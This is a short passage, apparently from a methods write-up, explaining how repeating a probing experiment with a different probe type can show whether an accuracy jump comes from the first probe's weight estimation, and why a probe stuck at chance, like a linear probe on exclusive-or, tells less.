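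The last repetition uses a different type of probe with the same training draws and test items. If the second probe's accuracy rises smoothly over the range where the first probe's jumped, the jump came from how the first probe estimates its weights. The result is less informative if the second probe stays at chance at every training-set size, as a linear probe does on an exclusive-or.
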